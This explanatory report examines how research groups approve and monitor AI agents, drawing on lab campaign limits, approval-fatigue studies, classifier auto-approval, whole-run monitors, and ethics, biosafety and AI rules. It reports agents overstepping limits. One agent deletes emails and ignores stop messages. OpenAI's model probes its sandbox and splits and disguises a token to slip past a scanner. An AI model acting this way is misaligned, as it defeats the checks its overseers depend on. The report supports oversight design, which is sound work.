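In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost the rule about waiting when it condensed the messages to fit its working memory. It started deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

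An instruction is text that the model processes along with everything else. It works only if the model still has it, interprets it as the user meant it, and gives it priority over any conflicting text. Yue's rule apparently failed because the model no longer had it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI's model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results and followed the wrong one.

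Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a permission on every request. If Yue's agent had used a login that could read messages but not delete them, the mail service would have refused the deletions regardless of what the model remembered.

Enforced permissions have weaknesses too. They can be broader than their owner thinks, like the access token that PocketOS's agent found. They are also often coarse, so an agent allowed to email a meeting time can also email unpublished yields. And a persistent agent may look for a way around them. OpenAI reports that its model spent an hour finding the vulnerability that let it open pull request 287. A group should still have software enforce every limit it can state exactly, and use instructions for the rest, such as not wasting an expert's time.

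### Campaign limits in a Toronto laboratory

Limits on methods, wells and budgets are easy to state exactly. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto let an agent choose measurements on a real instrument within such limits. They wanted to find which of six oxidants best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a particular azo compound, a type used in dyes. People prepared 28 wells, with four amounts of each oxidant and four controls. The agent decided which well to inject next into an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass, and then interpreted the result.

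The campaign worked like this:

1. The researcher describes what the campaign needs, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, how to score results, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells.
2. The researcher reviews the limits and approves them once.
3. A separate switch lets the agent submit jobs. The researcher has to turn it on, and can turn it off at any time.
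4. Software on the laboratory's server checks every request against the switch, the emergency stop, the limits and the method. The instrument's own computer then checks that the method is on its approved list and that the instrument is available.
5. When a result arrives, the agent reads it and picks the next well without asking.

The agent's longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If it had needed approval for each injection, the instrument could have stood idle for most of those hours. The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched the ranking from a scripted analysis, and three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the product.

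The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet turned on the switch | 1 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent was repeating an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

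Only the refusal in the top row was about authority. The agent responded well by posting its request where the researcher could see it and turn on the switch. The other 11 refusals usefully prevented duplicates and collisions, but a good booking system would do the same. The agent never submitted a job with an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget. The campaign therefore shows that an agent can do useful work within enforced limits, but provides little evidence of how well those limits would hold against an agent that tried to get around them.

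Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent made 11 injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and that a blank run also took place while the team developed the method. None of these 12 injections counted towards the limit, so the approved budget covered only 20 of the instrument's 32 injections.

The limit was changed outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the database record. The reason was legitimate, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. Still, the limit is only as secure as the record that holds it, and an amendment needs the same review as the original approval.

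Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in physical operation. The software also doesn't assess chemical hazards, so it would pass a request that used a permitted well and an approved method even if the well's contents were dangerous. This mattered less in Toronto because chemists had reviewed the design and people had prepared the plate. Before an agent prepares its own reactions, someone would need to assess the hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this before a person approves the limits.

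The size of a budget can also affect how an agent works. The team later had the agent choose wells from the saved data under different budgets, using a simulated instrument. With tight budgets, it typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one run where it could measure all 28 wells, it went through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at the 21st injection. This was only a single run, but a researcher who sets a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search.

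### How many stops does per-action approval need?

A group that approves actions one at a time doesn't have to foresee a whole campaign. It still needs a rule for which actions require approval, because asking about every database query would be pointless. Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in two public benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

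The simplest rule stops the agent before any action that changes something. Once the agent has read data, the session-aware rule also stops it before it can send any to an unapproved destination. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace it to a particular action in 29 of them.

| When the agent must ask | Traced attack actions stopped | Stops in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
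| Only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware rule | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware rule, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The session-aware rule stopped 11 more attacks than the simple one, with only nine more stops. The bottom row shows that the whole gain comes from treating web page visits as a way for data to leave. That is reasonable, because a request for a web page can carry private data to the site's owner. But a group whose agent needs to browse freely might not accept this rule, and would then lose the benefit.

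Nine extra stops is a small increase only because the earlier rule already stopped the agent often. The session-aware rule stops the agent at about one in five of its calls in harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a stop. No person answered the approval requests in the replay, so it also can't show what would have happened after each stop. All 29 attacks could still have gone ahead if somebody had clicked "approve".

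### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably fine.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where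 they might have been more careful.

In another experiment, people did much better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. The most likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe and judging them was the volunteers' only task, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones. Someone reviewing a fairly reliable agent is in the testers' position, and gets less practice at noticing mistakes as the agent makes fewer of them.

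For the public release in the waiting rule's example, checking first saves an average of $340 if the reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes and $125 if the reviewer catches 5%. The lower figure is barely more than the $100 cost of waiting.

Approval sometimes fails because the prompt tells the user too little or because the user doesn't review it carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the command runs a script, the user can't tell from it what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Software practitioners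 interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approvals are therefore poor evidence that a person trusts the agent with that kind of action.

Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when they have more information, but they take longer to decide. Hossain and colleagues gave some volunteers the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. These volunteers approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. A fourth group saw the same facts organized around the action's overall consequence. That group approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and took 33 seconds, though the sample was too small to show that organizing the facts this way reduced unsafe approvals. It also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests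 than the group with the ordinary prompt (86% against 92%).

Many experienced users seem to stop approving each action. According to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the agent instead of approving each step, which suits code that version control can restore. Supervision is a poor way to stop an email, because the user has to interrupt before the agent sends it.

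Setting rules in advance could spare people most of these approval requests, but only if they actually decide then what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group with rules blocked 40% of the seven actions that went beyond the task, while the group that reviewed every action blocked 60%.

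The reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was already working. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone in every group allowed. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the result suggests that a campaign limit should give a definite answer in advance, such as "no more than 20 injections", because a rule like "check with me about large orders" creates another prompt.

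Anthropic's data hint that people's attention is better spent on plans than on single actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject plans more for taste than for safety, but they are engaging with them. The chemist could therefore review the plan and limits for the plate closely on Monday, and have the agent ask during the week only about irreversible actions such as the email. With only one request that week, the chemist would be more likely to read it carefully than if it came after fifty others in an afternoon.

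### Classifiers that answer in place of a person

Anthropic's alternative is to let software answer most approval requests. In its "auto mode", a language model used as a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan.

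The agent can read files and edit those inside the current project without going through the classifier, because version control keeps the edits reviewable. The classifier judges most other actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about the actions the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person for approval.

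The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic reports that it did worse on real cases, missing 17% (about nine) of the 52 actions in which its agents had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

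Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users and their tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

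A classifier that passes difficult cases to a person also depends on that person's judgement. In one of Yan's groups, a model first sorted the 18 actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

All these tests involve software or everyday office tasks. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't determine what a plate's wells hold from the command to run it. A laboratory would have to connect the classifier to its sample records and then test it on laboratory mistakes before relying on it as much as programmers do.

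### Monitoring the whole run

A person or classifier that judges one action at a time can miss a violation that builds up over several. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request breaks the user's rule only because the agent earlier copied the raw rows into the file.

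OpenAI saw an agent do something similar on purpose. While working on another problem, the long-running model that opened pull request 287 noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation system, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole string never appeared in what the scanner checked. It stated openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

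OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because they have time to learn what the checks overlook. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so luck may partly explain the low severity rating. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and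 OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less. If the safeguards interrupt too often, users may start to dismiss their alerts the way they dismiss permission requests.

A monitor can also track data instead of judging the agent's intentions. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files each new file came from. If the agent tries to send report.csv, for example, the record shows the file contains material from the raw invoices. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A research group could use the same method to keep a collaborator's unpublished measurements out of any file that leaves the laboratory, but only if the monitor can observe every program that handles them.

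Pausing a run protects the outside world only if the pause comes before the irreversible step. OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox before it opened the pull request, so a monitor watching throughout the run would have had that hour to notice the attempts and stop them. If the monitor had checked the run only after it finished, the contestants would already have found the pull request.

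## Which research actions do existing rules require to be approved in advance?

A group deciding which of its agent's actions need advance approval can borrow some requirements from the rules that already bind human researchers. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and DNA suppliers approve or refuse certain kinds of work before it starts, and governments have begun to write rules for AI agents.

### Why ethics boards decide first

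In the United States, regulations called the Common Rule cover research on people that a federal agency conducts or supports. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a federally supported study that needs approval from an ethics board (officially an institutional review board) may not begin until the institution has certified that the board approved it. To approve a study, the board must find that it minimises risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that participants will give informed consent unless the study qualifies for a waiver.

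A board has to review research in advance largely because it can require changes as well as refuse approval. NTU's *Journal/Publisher requesting for ethics approvals*, a page from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, rules out retrospective approval because researchers can't apply recommended changes to a study they have already carried out. UWE Bristol's *Policy for applying for retrospective ethical approval* (2020) allows it only if applicants show that exceptional circumstances kept them from applying earlier and a majority of the full committee agrees that it could approve the study without conditions. The Common Rule has no procedure for approving finished research, and the US Office for Human Research Protections has taken the position that boards have no authority to do so.

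Journals have more discretion when approval is late or missing, because they can still refuse to publish. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on such cases. In one, researchers got permission to use their data only after the study, from the government of the country where they had done it. The journal planned to publish the paper with an editorial explaining why, since the general view was that publication served the public interest. In another case, an editor asked COPE whether a postdated approval letter would be acceptable. A few council members gave advice, which isn't formal guidance, partly on how to find out the law and practice in the country concerned. Some countries don't require ethics approval for every study, and for these COPE asks for evidence of due care, such as avoiding coercion and protecting confidentiality. In all three situations, the editor can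 decide only what to do with the paper, because the data have already been collected.

The Common Rule wouldn't have required the chemist's agent to get approval before emailing the expert. The rule defines a human subject as someone about whom an investigator obtains information, and the agent asked about a reaction mechanism. If the agent instead emailed 200 chemists to ask how often they leave failed reactions out of their papers, it would be collecting information about people. The survey might be exempt if the agent recorded the answers without anything that identifies the chemists. If it stored their names beside admissions that could damage their reputations, a board would have to carry out at least a limited review.

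The regulations also apply when researchers begin a project without intending to involve people and later propose to do so. A board must review the change before it is made, unless the new work is exempt or the agency has waived the requirement. This would be a natural point for an agent to seek approval.

### The Zurich persuasion study

Prior review can fail to protect research subjects. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions for others to argue against. Their bots posted 1,783 comments over four months ending in March 2025, without the users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and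 a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Most users could object only after the forum's moderators told them about the experiment in late April.

Before the experiment, an ethics committee reviewed a project of four studies, one of which used chatbots in online forums, according to a university spokeswoman quoted in the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, the university told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators said that the team switched from arguments based on general values to arguments personalised for each user without going back to the committee, in which case the committee had reviewed a milder experiment than the one that took place.

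The team did have a form of approval for each action, since one of the researchers checked the comments for harmful or unethical content. But that person could only judge the wording, so a polite comment from an invented trauma counsellor might pass even though the reader hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

The Common Rule, which didn't apply in Zurich, lets a board waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and doesn't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. The team could have argued that telling users about the bots would have spoiled the test. They would have had more difficulty showing that posing as a survivor of sexual assault, on a forum that real survivors may read, carried only minimal risk.

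*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval after the disclosure, though it had warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, although they had argued that their findings would help people defend against manipulation. Moderators reasonably feared that publication would encourage more such experiments, but withholding the paper did nothing for the users who had already argued with the bots. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but could use only 478, because it discarded those that were later deleted. The people who wrote the other 583 posts were exposed to the experiment without contributing data to it.

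### Biosafety tiers

Ethics boards mostly ask whether a study may go ahead. Biosafety rules divide experiments more finely, by how much approval each needs and when. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets out six tiers in its guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made. MTSU (2026), a summary from Middle Tennessee State University, describes the criteria for each of the top three tiers.

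| Tier | What places an experiment there | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | The NIH director and the institution's biosafety committee approve it before it starts |
| III-B | Genes for toxins that are lethal to vertebrates in extremely small doses | An NIH office and the committee approve it before it starts |
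| III-C | Transferring such DNA or RNA into people | The committee approves it before it starts |
| III-D | Most work with disease-causing agents, many animal experiments, and cultures of more than 10 litres | The committee approves it before it starts |
| III-E | Lower-risk work that no other tier covers | The researcher notifies the committee as the work starts |
| III-F | Work that poses little risk, such as many experiments with standard laboratory strains | Nothing under the guidelines |

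These tiers resemble Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, but the tiers depend mainly on how dangerous the material is. A plate of harmless bacteria is in the lowest tier even though nobody can recover the ingredients. GPT-5's plates at Ginkgo probably counted as exempt too, because their DNA worked outside living cells.

Researchers can usually determine the tier from facts known in advance, such as the organism, the inserted gene and the culture volume. This makes the tiers easier to apply than a rule that depends on predicting what an experiment will do, but it also means that a small change to the experiment can change the tier. An agent that improves a process in a two-litre culture of a standard strain and then scales it up to 12 litres has moved from exempt work to work that needs approval. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers to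 register an experiment if they are unsure of its category, and an agent could follow the same default.

If an organisation receives NIH support for this kind of research, the guidelines apply to all such projects there, including those NIH doesn't fund, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

NIH plans to replace the existing tiers, but they remain in force until a new policy takes effect. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy, released on 19 August, that would cover naturally occurring disease agents as well as modified ones and exclude genetically modified plants. The public can comment until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text.

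NIH's draft policy still matches oversight to risk, assigning some work to federal officials, some to the institution's committee and some to the investigator, but it changes which experiments need approval. Currently, a committee must approve every transfer of recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA into research participants. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) would limit this requirement to products that can shed, replicate or integrate and those that need riskier handling, and extend it to studies that deliberately give people certain unmodified disease agents.

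### Who checks an order for synthetic DNA?

Many companies that make synthetic DNA run two checks before production, which can stop an order that the laboratory's own committee never hears about. Sequence screening compares the order with DNA from dangerous organisms and toxins. Customer screening checks who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Because the supplier runs both checks, they apply whether a person or an agent chose the sequence, and they don't depend on the agent remembering its instructions.

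In the US, the legal basis for these checks is unsettled. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010, through the revised guidance in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), to the White House's 2024 framework. That framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it. In early September 2026, the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, still listed the new version as pending.

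Even a revised framework would cover only some buyers. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress would have to act before the government could extend the requirement beyond federally funded research. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

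The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

When an agent orders synthetic DNA, the customer is presumably the person or organisation whose account it uses, since the agent has no legal identity to check. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 framework, a cloud laboratory or contract research company that doesn't itself sell synthetic DNA counts as a customer. If a university chemist's agent sends an experiment to such a laboratory, and the laboratory buys the DNA, the supplier checks the laboratory and may never learn that the agent chose the sequence.

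Customer screening is weaker when an AI agent orders DNA without human review, because an established laboratory's good record is little evidence about a sequence that nobody there has looked at. A laboratory can partly make up for this by having a person approve DNA orders and answer the supplier's questions. This adds little work if someone already sends the day's purchases together.

### Rules written for AI systems

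Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it generally doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article requires prior approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

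Most research agents probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, policing and parts of regulated products such as medical devices, but not ordinary laboratory work. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A general-purpose agent that a laboratory rents may not qualify for that exemption, because its developer built it for many uses, but running ordinary laboratory experiments still wouldn't make it high-risk. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

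Singapore's guidance addresses irreversible actions more directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent could do, and contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation.

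On email, this agrees with the stricter of the classification schemes. Treating every payment as irreversible seems too cautious for a laboratory, which can often cancel a reagent order for a fee, but the framework lets users set an amount above which an agent must ask before purchasing. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task.

The June update of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version, keeps the recommendation about irreversible actions and acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the additions include monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Both figures are easy to collect. A reviewer may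 approve everything because the agent is good, but approving a 40-line protocol in two seconds shows that the reviewer hasn't read it.

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the ministry MDDI, presents the framework as guidance for organisations, so its provisions are not binding.

### What happens when the agent changes its plan?

The older research rules were designed for a named investigator who writes a protocol, gets it approved and then follows it. If she breaks the rules, her university can warn her and her funder can withdraw its money. An agent has no career or grant to lose, so these penalties still have to fall on the person who runs it, who may not know what the agent changed overnight.

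The rules do allow for changes, though they treat them differently.

| Change during the work | What US rules require |
|---|---|
| New mixtures of the same harmless ingredients | Usually nothing |
| A standard bacterial strain grown in 12 litres instead of two | Approval from the biosafety committee first |
| An extra question in a survey that a board has approved | Approval first, possibly from a single reviewer |
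| A survey of people, added to a project that involved none | Ethics review first, unless the survey is exempt |
| Stopping a procedure that is putting a participant in immediate danger | Nothing beforehand, but the board must hear about it promptly |

The danger exception is the ethics board's version of the overheating incubator.

Reviewers could fit an agent into this system by approving a bounded protocol, like the campaign limits in the Toronto laboratory. Approvals already work this way to some extent. An ethics board approves how a study recruits people without reviewing each recruit. NIH's draft policy would let a biosafety approval last up to three years and require new approval only for changes that could affect the original safety assessment.

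The practical argument for bounds is strong. A full ethics board can approve a study only at a meeting attended by most of its members, including one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific. It can't meet 20 times a night to approve each change an agent makes to its plan. A single reviewer doing the job instead would see a long series of harmless requests, and Anthropic's testers became worse at noticing a dangerous request under those conditions.

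The argument for renewed approval is that bounds cover only what somebody foresaw. A reviewer may permit 30 chemicals without considering what happens when the agent mixes two of them. Small changes can also add up. Suppose an ethics board approves a survey, and an agent rewrites the reminder email each day to get more replies, making each version slightly more insistent than the last. No single edit looks important, but the tenth version pressures people in a way the board would not have accepted. Singapore's updated framework recommends change management to stop small modifications from having large effects.

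Someone other than the agent should also decide which changes are material. An agent could know that material changes need approval but misjudge which of its changes are material, just as Claude Mythos 5 knew that a real attack would be wrong but mistook the real internet for a simulation. The Common Rule addresses this problem with human investigators by requiring boards to have a procedure for deciding which projects need confirmation, from someone other than the investigators, that no material change has occurred.

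Bounds are better where software can check every limit and the reviewer has considered the combinations, as with mixtures of ordinary salts and sugars. Renewed approval makes more sense when a change alters the facts behind the original decision, such as by adding a new organism, a new group of people or a new recipient for the data. A laboratory can enforce much of this by treating anything not on the approved list as a material change until a person decides otherwise.

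The Common Rule also offers a way to make those decisions quickly. It lets one experienced reviewer approve a minor change to a study, but only the full board may reject one. A laboratory could likewise let a designated colleague approve small changes within the hour and send the doubtful ones to the chemist. A list of permitted actions would still not catch changes to the wording of the reminder emails, because the agent would be sending the same kind of message to the same people. The board would have to approve the exact wording of those emails, and the agent would have to ask before changing it.
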